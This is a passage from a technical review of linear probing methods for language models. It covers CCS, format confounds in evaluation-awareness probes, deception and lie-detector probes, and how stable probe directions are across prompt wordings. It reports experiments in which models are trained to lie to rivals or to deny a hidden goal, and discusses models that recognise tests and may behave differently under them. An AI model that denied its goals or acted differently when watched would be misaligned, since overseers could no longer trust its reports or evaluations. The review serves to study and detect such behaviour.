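| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 68% | 77% | 69% | 85% |
| Default template | 66% | 66% | 65% | 66% | 81% |
| Literal template | 73% | 79% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Professor template | 76% | 79% | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The random words had the same effect as before. Alice's stated opinion affected the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the implied-opinion result on any of three models.

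The template rows help to explain why wording matters. Logistic regression scored 81% with every template, so the correct answer was about equally easy to read from the activations each time. The wording probably changed how prominent the answer was compared with everything else.

### How a shared word survives subtraction

The planted word still affects the difference between the two activations in a pair, even though both texts end with that word. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because models can represent a combination of two features along its own direction. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" moves the activation by u + v in texts with "Banana" and by u − v in texts with "Shed". Centring subtracts the average shift, u, and leaves +v for "Banana" and −v for "Shed", so the two words can still be told apart.

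If v is longer than truth's contribution, PC1 represents the word. CCS can also learn the word, because v enters the two texts of a pair with opposite signs, as truth's contribution does.

The remedy in the table centres each group of pairs separately. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each pair, which mostly cancels truth but keeps the word, and then cluster these averages. Centring removes u + v within the "Banana" cluster and u − v within the "Shed" cluster, leaving only truth. This works if the clusters match the distracting feature. It greatly raised accuracy for random words, but made almost no difference to PCA in the Alice experiment, or to either method when only the template changed.

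### Do the pairs or the loss do the work?

CCS owes much of its success to the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues also ran PCA on the same centred differences, and it averaged 70.1% accuracy, which is 98% of CCS's. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that the pairs and standard unsupervised learning therefore account for much of CCS's accuracy, and that the consistency loss may matter little. In their experiments, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

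The similarity is less surprising once the variance is written out. Let X and Y be the centred scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Then

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on pair differences already rewards both confidence and consistency.

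Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on LLaMA-2-7B with the full CCS loss and with each of its two terms separately. Across five datasets, accuracy was 87% to 100% with the full loss, 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. The confidence loss was meant to rule out probes that always output 0.5, but it also pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, which were often the right directions in these datasets because of how the pairs were built.

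They also found cases where CCS clearly beat PCA. When they took activations from the full stop after the answer, PCA was near chance on three datasets:

| Dataset | PC1 | Best of the first five components | CCS (median) | Cross term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (PC4) | 92% | 93% |
| Cities | 51% | 97% (PC2) | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (PC2) | 93% | 93% |

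The differences contained information about truth, but they varied more along another direction. Suppose the two texts' scores, X and Y, are independent along one direction, with variance 10 each. The variance of their difference is 20. Along the truth direction, one text scores +2 and the other −2, so the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. PCA chooses the first direction even though the scores along it are not consistent at all. Schouten and Bloem's alternative, in the last column, keeps only the cross term −2E[XY], which is 0 for the first direction and 8 for the truth direction.

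Consistency therefore helps when a large nuisance varies independently in the two texts, but not against "Banana" and "Shed", because the direction v is as consistent as truth.

### Replies and newer methods

Burns and colleagues presented CCS as a proof of concept and described their evidence that it finds truth as preliminary. Their argument was also about features language models are likely to have, so a theorem about arbitrary rules doesn't refute it. The planted features are stronger evidence against their argument because the models represented them and CCS found them.

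One reply is to add more consistency constraints, which Burns and colleagues list as a possible improvement. A rule for "and" would exclude the random words, since the word appended to "A and B" doesn't depend on the words appended to A and to B. But Alice's beliefs would also obey the rule if they are coherent. Another reply is that a model has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing the beliefs of many people and groups would help a model predict text from the internet, but neither side has counted the features.

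Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a different kind of constraint. Burns is one of the paper's authors. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels instead of a direction, and scores each set by

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where P is the probability that the language model gives to label yᵢ for text xᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled true. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels matched fine-tuning on correct ones on TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to maths problems.

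They also designed a task that the method should fail. The method had to choose the better of two poems, and the "correct" choice was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing. Coherence can recover a concept that the model already associates with the task, but it can't reveal that the researcher had a different one in mind.

Contrast pairs remain useful when labels are available. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tunes models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually still recover the correct answer, and logistic regression on contrast pairs works best.

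The most recent stress test, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), covers CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and a probe trained on easier labelled examples. Llama 3.1 8B had to judge which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. Adding a professor's opinion, which was right half the time, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Clustering before centring did not help appreciably with the professor's opinion, and combining many probes helped only in some cases.

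### Making truth the largest contrast

Ordinary datasets can contain competing features that nobody planted. In the COPA dataset, the task is to choose which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction in its pairs separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second most consistent direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

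Canavan and colleagues found a similar problem in LIAR, a set of statements by politicians and others. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

A low CCS loss or a large principal component therefore identifies the most prominent contrast in the data, and whoever builds the dataset must make sure that this contrast is the intended concept. The eigenvalues can give some warning when it may not be. In Schouten and Bloem's analysis, one eigenvalue stood out for the Amazon reviews and two stood out for COPA. But a single large eigenvalue can also come from a planted word.

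The variance of the truth feature also depends on the balance of answers. If "Yes" is correct for a fraction r of the questions, the feature's variance after centring is 4r(1 − r) times its variance in a balanced set. That is 36% when r is 0.9 and 4% when r is 0.99. A truth feature with variance 4 in a balanced set would therefore have variance 1.44 at r = 0.9, less than a nuisance feature with variance 2.

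Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, as this calculation predicts. When trained only on incorrect solutions, both methods did about as well as on a balanced set, or better, which the calculation doesn't explain. This may be because some solutions were more obviously wrong than others, so truth still varied in strength after centring.

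A researcher can balance the answers without knowing them by including the opposite of each question, such as "Is Tokyo outside Japan?". A known distractor can be cancelled in a similar way. If the researcher runs each question once with "Banana" and once with "Shed", v has opposite signs in the two differences, so averaging them removes it. The same could be done with Alice's two possible opinions, but not with the sentiment in COPA until someone has noticed it.

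## Experiments that separate the concept from its usual cues

Running each question once with "Banana" and once with "Shed" is a simple crossed design. The researcher varies the concept and a suspected cue independently, so that each appears with and without the other, and checks whether the probe's scores change with the concept or with the cue.

Let C be +1 for texts that have the concept and −1 for texts that don't, and let F record the cue in the same way. Suppose a probe's average score is aC + bF. In ordinary data the cue always accompanies the concept, so F = C and the two groups differ by 2(a + b), which doesn't reveal a and b separately. If the cue always opposes the concept, F = −C and the gap is 2(a − b). With average scores from all four combinations, the researcher can solve for both parts:

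concept effect: 2a = ½ [(s₊₊ + s₊₋) − (s₋₊ + s₋₋)]

cue effect: 2b = ½ [(s₊₊ + s₋₊) − (s₊₋ + s₋₋)]

The first subscript is the sign of C and the second is the sign of F.

### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call deployment. Safety tests would mean less if models behaved better whenever they recognised one. Researchers often look for this awareness by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options, and a probe could learn that instead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed format with context:

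| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and maths | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations | Chat requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote each suitable request as a multiple-choice question or a structured word problem, without labeling it a test.

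Devbunova trained logistic probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data for the standard probe covered only the usual contrast, with 1,076 benchmark questions and as many ordinary chat requests. The paired probe used data from all four cells, with 20% held out for testing. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24, followed by the two effects calculated with the formulas above.

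| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Rewritten requests | Ordinary requests | Context effect | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 2 points | 97 points |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 96 points | 3 points |

The standard probe follows format almost entirely, though it looks nearly perfect on the two cells it trained on. Its results were similar at every reported layer, from 8 to 31.

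Devbunova ruled out two simpler explanations for the standard probe's behaviour, prompt length and formal language. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for chat requests, so she sampled chat requests to match the benchmark lengths before training. She also had ordinary requests rewritten in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure. The probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so it responds to the template rather than the tone.

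Some rewritten questions accidentally included an answer. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. Leaving this small flaw in place would have made the format effect look much weaker.

### What the paired probe learned

Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context once format stops predicting the label. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence against the standard probe.

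One problem is that the labels record where a text came from, which may not match what it looks like to the model. The first line of a MuTual dialogue doesn't test anything without the question that normally follows it, while a chat request rewritten with four lettered options looks just like a test. Someone who didn't know the sources might agree with the standard probe about both texts.

Each cell also has its own sources, which its training and test examples share. The paired probe could therefore learn to recognise MuTual lines and benchmark questions separately and put both in the evaluation group. Cover's theorem implies that a linear probe could learn even a meaningless grouping of the four cells if they form tight, distinct clusters. A useful control would train a probe to separate benchmark questions and ordinary requests from MuTual lines and rewritten requests. If this probe also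 reached about 98% accuracy, the paired probe's accuracy would be poor evidence that it had learned context.

Prompt length is another possible cue, because evaluation prompts are shorter in both formats. MuTual lines are shorter than the chat requests, and benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten requests. Devbunova matched length only for the standard probe's two cells.

The paired probe did badly on evaluation prompts from new sources. It classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. These prompts resemble requests from real users, so they may contain nothing that reveals a test. But the same is true of the MuTual lines, and the probe classified all of those as evaluation. The difference is easier to explain if the probe recognises the sources it trained on.

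Devbunova used only one model. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave the same crossed prompts to 32 open models and had the models classify them. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but scored only 0.508 on the crossed prompts, because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test. Format therefore distorts many models' classifications, but this experiment doesn't test whether it also misleads probes of those models. The low scores may also be partly due to the labels.

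In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues trained probes on prompts from another dataset and tested them on reworded versions of held-out prompts. AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even where Gemma's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They take this to mean that the models represent evaluation independently of format. Rewording rules out exact phrasing as the cue, but it preserves the content, so a probe that relied on topic would also score well.

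*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 matched pairs of prompts rather than a crossed design. Each pair presents the same task once as a request for help and once with wording that suggests a test, such as a reference to a benchmark. The two versions have the same style, length and topic, so format is an unlikely cue. A probe could still learn to detect any mention of testing. Adding deployment prompts in which a user asks for help writing a benchmark would check for this, because those prompts mention a test without being part of one.

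### Truth and the prescribed answer

Lie detection has a longer history of such failures. Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) argued that existing probes fail to generalise. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) cite this work among the evidence that probes can fail under changes such as negation, which suggests that they rely on superficial cues. Negation lets truth vary independently of wording, as in Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities.

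*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) varies the truth independently of the answer a model is supposed to give. In its game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each trial assigns random letters to the two values, so no letter always means 1. For example, if the bit is 1, with K standing for 1 and L for 0, the model should answer K to an ally and L to a rival.

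On ally trials, the bit and the prescribed answer have identical labels, so a probe trained only on those trials could be named after either. On rival trials, the labels are opposites. Reversing the labels reverses which trial in each pair should score higher, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

A very low score for truth is therefore a very high score for the prescribed answer. Without knowing this, researchers could read a below-chance score on a truth probe as a sign that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

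Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and hence 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations in all three training runs, so the activations still contained information about the truth.

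The mixed probes had the advantage of training on labelled rival trials and on about twice as many examples (700 against roughly 350). Jayabahu didn't equalise the amounts, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. It does show that the bit was linearly readable. A linear probe couldn't have computed the bit from the user's role and the prescribed answer alone, because the bit equals the answer for allies and the opposite of the answer for rivals.

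The mixed probe may have been reading only a copy of the system prompt. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version it was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. The delay is evidence against simple copying. No model lied reliably in this version, though, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

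The truth and the prescribed answer give identical labels on ally trials, so a probe trained on those trials may follow either one and has to be tested on rival trials to tell which. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally trials had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

Refitting a probe for every condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 instructions for dealing with rivals, leaving its weights unchanged. He trained one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction, then froze it and tested it under the other 14. Its AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When he refitted the probe on ally trials for each instruction, the range was 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both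 were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. Someone who saw only the refitted scores might have concluded that certain instructions stopped the model from representing the truth.

A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu took a mixed probe fitted on the stated-bit game and applied it unchanged to the inferred-bit version, its score fell to 0.282, although probes refitted on that version reached 1.000.

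Jayabahu cites Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) as the closest precedent. They found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a second direction that depends on whether the statement is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two.

### Honest texts that resemble lies

Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on texts that contain typical signs of deception but aren't meant to mislead anyone. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues had trained both probes on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025, one on instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. Every test text is honest by construction, so any text a probe flags is a false positive.

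| Test | False positives, instruction probe | False positives, role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, reciting an actor's line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception, and can't distinguish a lie from a harmless line. False content alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the recitation and translation tests both reuse deceptive replies from the role-play data, but only recitation produces a high rate. One difference is that an actor answers another character's question in the first person, while a translator works on a text someone else supplied.

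The low rate for the alien persona may mean little. In the published example, the alien says that the largest country on Earth is Russia, which is true, so even a probe that responded to any falsehood should not flag it.

These tests cover only half of a crossed design, because they include the cue but never deception. They show that the cues can trigger the probes, but not whether a real lie in the same setting would score even higher.

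The rates also depend on the threshold above which a probe flags a text. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released for setting this threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies detected from at least 96% to 73.2%, so the corrected threshold must be stricter. If Gupta and colleagues used the released threshold, the correction would probably lower their false positive rates too. An AUROC comparing the harmless texts with genuine lies would not depend on a threshold.

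The researchers who built the probes don't appear to have responded directly to these tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, the original paper acknowledges that its probes may detect topics related to deception. Chughtai, who worked on the probes, later wrote *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) with Smith and Nanda. In that paper, which came out before the stress tests, they discuss a related problem. They consider training detectors on statements a model knows to be false, which avoids having to establish intent, but note that one could argue fiction isn't false. If it isn't, even a detector of falsehoods would be wrong to flag an actor's line.

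Fiction is also a problem in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), whose baseline deception probe flagged many harmless requests for stories. The probe also flagged a truthful response. The paper suggests that it may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role, such as company spokesperson, calls for a lie. If so, the probe tracks whether the model is doing what its role requires.

### Truth against compliance

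von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that possibility. In their compliance test, a system prompt asks for the answer to a sum in square brackets. For "What is 7+6?", one reply is (13), which is correct but breaks the rule, and the other is [11], which is wrong but follows it. A second test uses a game that rewards wrong answers, so that the model considers the false reply more likely. In a third, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.

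They also had models answer questions as characters, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. When each answer follows the prompt that produced it, a reader can tell from the prompt alone whether the answer is true. So they put both the model's normal, true answer and the character's false answer after the same character prompt, a set-up they call shared-persona prefill.

The table gives AUROCs for truth in Llama 3.3 70B for five of the eight published probes they tested, followed by their own.

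| Probe's training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Shared persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (PCA) | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.824 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (logistic) | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
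| von Klinski and colleagues' own mixture | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

All five published probes fall below chance on compliance. The only published probe that did well there scored 0.956. It came from a single pair of replies to "Are you being deceptive?" and scored 0.000 on persona belief.

In the first three tests, the cue always opposes truth, so the gap between true and false answers is 2(a − b). A score near 0 means the cue outweighs truth. A score near 1 means truth outweighs the cue. Even then, b may not be zero, so the cue could still mislead the probe where the signal for truth is weaker.

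The new probe's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, as its authors acknowledge, because its training data was built to separate these cues from truth. The data included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, which made the false reply both compliant and likely. The score of 0.976 is stronger evidence, since the training data contained no such characters.

### The same words from an honest model and a lying one

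When researchers prompt a model to lie, the instruction is a cue that a detector could pick up instead of the lie. Cooney and colleagues removed this cue by fine-tuning 13 models to hold a hidden belief, visible in their written reasoning, and deny it when asked. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracies on lies and on honest answers, where 0.50 is chance) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the fine-tuned models.

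Broader training data seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts. In much of this data, a model answers a question and then a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?", and either answer can be honest or dishonest. All four combinations occur, so a probe can't get the second label right just by detecting whether the first answer was a lie.

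The next experiment compared two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Because both models give the same denial, this comparison excludes textual cues that other designs would have to vary one at a time.

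The two models have different weights, so the probe might be detecting that one of them was trained on this goal. Another test by Hollinsworth and colleagues makes this less likely. They trained a single model to pursue a hidden goal only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. A probe flagged 94% of its denials to those customers but 2% of its denials to free users, even though the weights were the same.

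These probes are small transformers that read many layers and token positions. Their success shows that the activations contain information about lying, but not that any single direction captures it.

### Value vectors and a psychological theory

A researcher who can't vary the cue may still be able to check a set of directions against an outside theory. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) did this for human values such as benevolence and achievement, asking whether the vectors that steer a model towards a value represent it or merely exploit a shortcut to the right output. Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For 20 evenly spaced values, the predicted cosine between the vectors for two values k steps apart is cos(18° × k).

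Abootorabi and colleagues extracted a vector for each value by several methods, subtracted the average vector, and compared the actual cosines with the predicted ones. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the rank correlation was 0.46 for the difference of means and 0.51 for a version that uses a sparse autoencoder. The correlation was 0.03 to 0.12 for three methods that optimise a vector directly for its effect on the output, although these vectors changed the model's choices about as well as the others did. They suggest that the optimised vectors rely on shortcuts.

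The difference between the two kinds of method remained after every question and answer was reworded, so the particular phrasing doesn't explain it, but the topic still might. Texts about neighbouring values tend to concern similar situations, so a vector that tracked those situations could reproduce much of the circle. A crossed version of the experiment would hold the situation fixed and vary the value. For instance, it could give two reasons for donating to charity, one expressing benevolence and the other a desire for status.

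A low correlation doesn't prove a shortcut either. Many vectors can have the same effect on an output, and optimisation may return one with large, arbitrary components unrelated to any value. Those components would hide the circle even if the rest of the vector represented the value.

The reported p-value for the best method, below 10⁻¹³, is also too small. It corresponds to 190 independent observations, but the 190 pairs of values are not independent because they come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the 20 values and recomputing the correlation would give a fairer test.

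### Cues that nobody varied

A crossed design can exclude a cue if the researcher can name it and write texts in which it doesn't match the concept. This is possible for prompt format, negation, a character's opinion and obedience to an instruction. Suppose the score also depends on another cue U, so that it equals aC + bF + gU. If U matches the concept in all four cells, then U = C and the measured concept effect is 2(a + g). Crossing removes the effect of F from this estimate, but not the effect of U. In Devbunova's paired data, U could be the source of the text or its length.

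Crossing the concept with every combination of ten two-valued cues would take 2,048 (2¹¹) kinds of text. Researchers can avoid most of this work by setting each cue at random in every text, independently of the concept. But they can randomise only the cues they control, and the words that express the concept still have other features.

Some cues can't be varied independently of the concept because the concept depends on them. If an evaluation prompt and a deployment prompt were identical, the model could not tell them apart. No experiment can settle which signs of a test are part of evaluation awareness and which are confounds, so the researcher must decide.

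The "Did you lie?" probe shows how easily experiments can miss a cue. On Gemma 4 31B, it had nearly perfect AUROCs when von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from likelihood, persona belief and compliance. But when they compared true and false answers after the same character prompt, its AUROC was 0.171. They conclude that the probe probably follows another, unidentified cue.

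## Repeated extraction: does a different prompt give the same direction?

Repeating the extraction with a different prompt can expose a problem even if the researcher doesn't suspect a particular cue, which they must do before they can vary that cue independently of the concept. If two prompts for the same concept give different directions, and sampling noise doesn't explain the difference, at least one direction contains something besides the concept.

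A researcher can repeat an extraction either with the same prompt wording and new examples, as in split-half agreement, or with the same examples and new wording for the concept. The two methods can give very different results.

### New examples under the same wording

As before, let m be the average difference within pairs and S the covariance of what remains. If each half of the data has n pairs, the two difference-of-means directions have a cosine of about

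‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + tr S / n)

Suppose truth contributes 4 to ‖m‖², tr S is 400 and each half has 50 pairs. Split-half agreement is then 4/12, or 0.33. Suppose also that the true statement in each pair is the more probable text, and that this adds another 4 to ‖m‖² along a perpendicular axis. Agreement rises to 8/16, or 0.50, although the direction is now 45 degrees away from truth. With 5,000 pairs in each half, agreement is at least 0.98 in both cases. High split-half agreement shows that the researcher has estimated m precisely, even if m mixes truth with something else.

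Low agreement between repeated extractions is also easy to misread. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 logistic probes for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", training each probe on 2,000 descriptions drawn from a pool of 10,000. Directions for the same concept typically had cosines of 0.8 to 0.9, so Zhao and colleagues represent each concept as a distribution of directions. But some of this spread is sampling error, which larger samples would reduce, so the spread is weak evidence that the concept occupies many directions.

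### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

The clearest study of new wordings is *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), in which Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues built probes for Llama-3.3-70B from six training sets. One set consists of pairs of texts that give opposite answers to questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" On the same test prompts, the AUROC of the best probe from each set ranged from 0.642 to 0.829.

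Two later studies used such probes to compare models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found that AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as model size increased in Gemma 2, but followed no steady trend in Qwen 2.5.

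Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much such results depend on the prompt. Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. The same task text follows both wordings in a pair. For each pair, Noël computed a difference of means in ten models from four families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

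Directions from the same pairing but separate sets of tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. These directions came from activations averaged over the prompt, and using only the last token gave similar cosines of 0.98 and 0.35.

The 0.9995 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both texts in a pair contain the same task. Subtraction removes most of what is specific to that task and leaves nearly the same difference every time. The direction from a single task has a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. In Manek's pairs, where the questions vary, a single pair gives only 0.14, and split-half agreement is 0.93.

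Noël also divided the variance of the directions into parts. Of that variance, 27.3% is shared by all pairings, 39.9% is specific to the evaluation wording and 31.5% is specific to the deployment wording. If these parts add, two pairings should have a cosine of about 0.67 when they share an evaluation wording, 0.59 when they share a deployment wording and 0.27 when they share neither. The average over all pairs of pairings would then be 0.37, which matches Noël's observed value. Two researchers who each wrote their own wordings should therefore expect a cosine closer to 0.27 (an angle of about 74 degrees) than to 0.37.

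That is still far more than chance, since random directions in these models would usually have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so the wordings do share something. On the same assumption, a direction from one pairing has a cosine of about 0.52 with the shared part, compared with about 0.83 for the average of all 36. Averaging over wordings therefore gets closer to the shared part, but it keeps any confound that the wordings share. The three deployment wordings that Noël prints in full all state that no one is grading or reviewing the exchange, so the shared part may include this statement.

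### The wording can reverse a trend

Noël scored each direction on 400 prompts, half labelled as tests and half as deployment. The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| across the layers, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. The table shows three pairings on four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the same evaluation wording, which describes a trial that human supervisors are watching.

| Deployment wording | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
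|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A correlation over four models can be extreme for trivial reasons. In the last row, the smallest model produces the whole trend because the three larger ones have almost the same score. But the trends aren't noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël refitted each pairing's slope on separate halves of the prompts, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to 0.87 for the full test.

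Of the 36 pairings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. The split was less even in two other model families, with positive correlations for 67% of pairings in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2.

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two published studies to wording, because both of their correlations fall within the range that the 36 pairings produce. A different wording could therefore have reversed either result, but wording probably doesn't explain why the results differ, because both studies appear to have used the same wording. Each describes a set of 203 contrast pairs that seems to come from Nguyen and colleagues. The studies did use different models. Six of Manek's 11 are Qwen models, which Chaudhary and colleagues left out of their main analysis.

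Differences in processing could also contribute. Noël wrote 12 programs that all fit the published description of the method but differ in details such as which tokens they average. The choice of program accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single component. At one point in the project, changing how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

### Dividing up the variance

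Noël uses generalizability theory to measure how much a score depends on the model. The theory covers measurements that depend on the tester's choices, and Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in full in a 1972 book. Suppose several examiners mark several essays by each student. A strict examiner lowers everyone's marks without changing the ranking, while an examiner who happens to like one student's style does change the ranking. Adding examiners corrects this, but having the same examiner mark more essays does not.

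Here the models are the students, the wordings are the examiners and the test prompts are the essays. The theory writes each score as a sum of effects: one for the model, one for the wording, one for the prompts, and interactions between them. The variance of each effect across the experiment is its variance component. The reliability of a comparison between models is then

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn)]

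where k is the number of wordings, n the number of blocks of test prompts, σ²(m) the variance between models, σ²(mw) the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, σ²(mi) the same for test prompts, and σ²(res) what is left. Reliability is 1 if the observed differences between models would persist under any wording and prompts, and 0 if none of them would.

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models account for 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one wording and one block of test prompts, reliability is 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that σ²(mw) is about 47 times σ²(m). Unlimited wordings, with the test prompts unchanged, would raise it to 0.54. The models' ranking also changes between pairings, with the largest model scoring highest under 14 and the smallest under 11.

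The 0.8% applies only to this set of models and wordings, so it doesn't show that models barely differ in evaluation awareness. The four models come from one family and may be similar. The model's share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. Noël also designed the wordings to vary, and a narrower set would probably have produced a smaller wording effect. Nobody has sampled the wordings that researchers would write on their own, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

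Noël recommends about nine wordings to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional standard. That estimate assumes models differ as much as the published scores suggest. The variance components for OLMo-2 give a similar figure of ten, but those for Qwen2.5 imply roughly 190, even with unlimited test prompts. A separate calculation, which treats the evaluation and deployment wordings as two sources of variance, gives 56 evaluation wordings. Nine is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it won't make every comparison reliable.

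### Directions with no content

Part of a published score may have nothing to do with evaluation. To estimate how much, Noël took Manek's contrast pairs and reversed a random selection of their differences before averaging:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢδᵢ, where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

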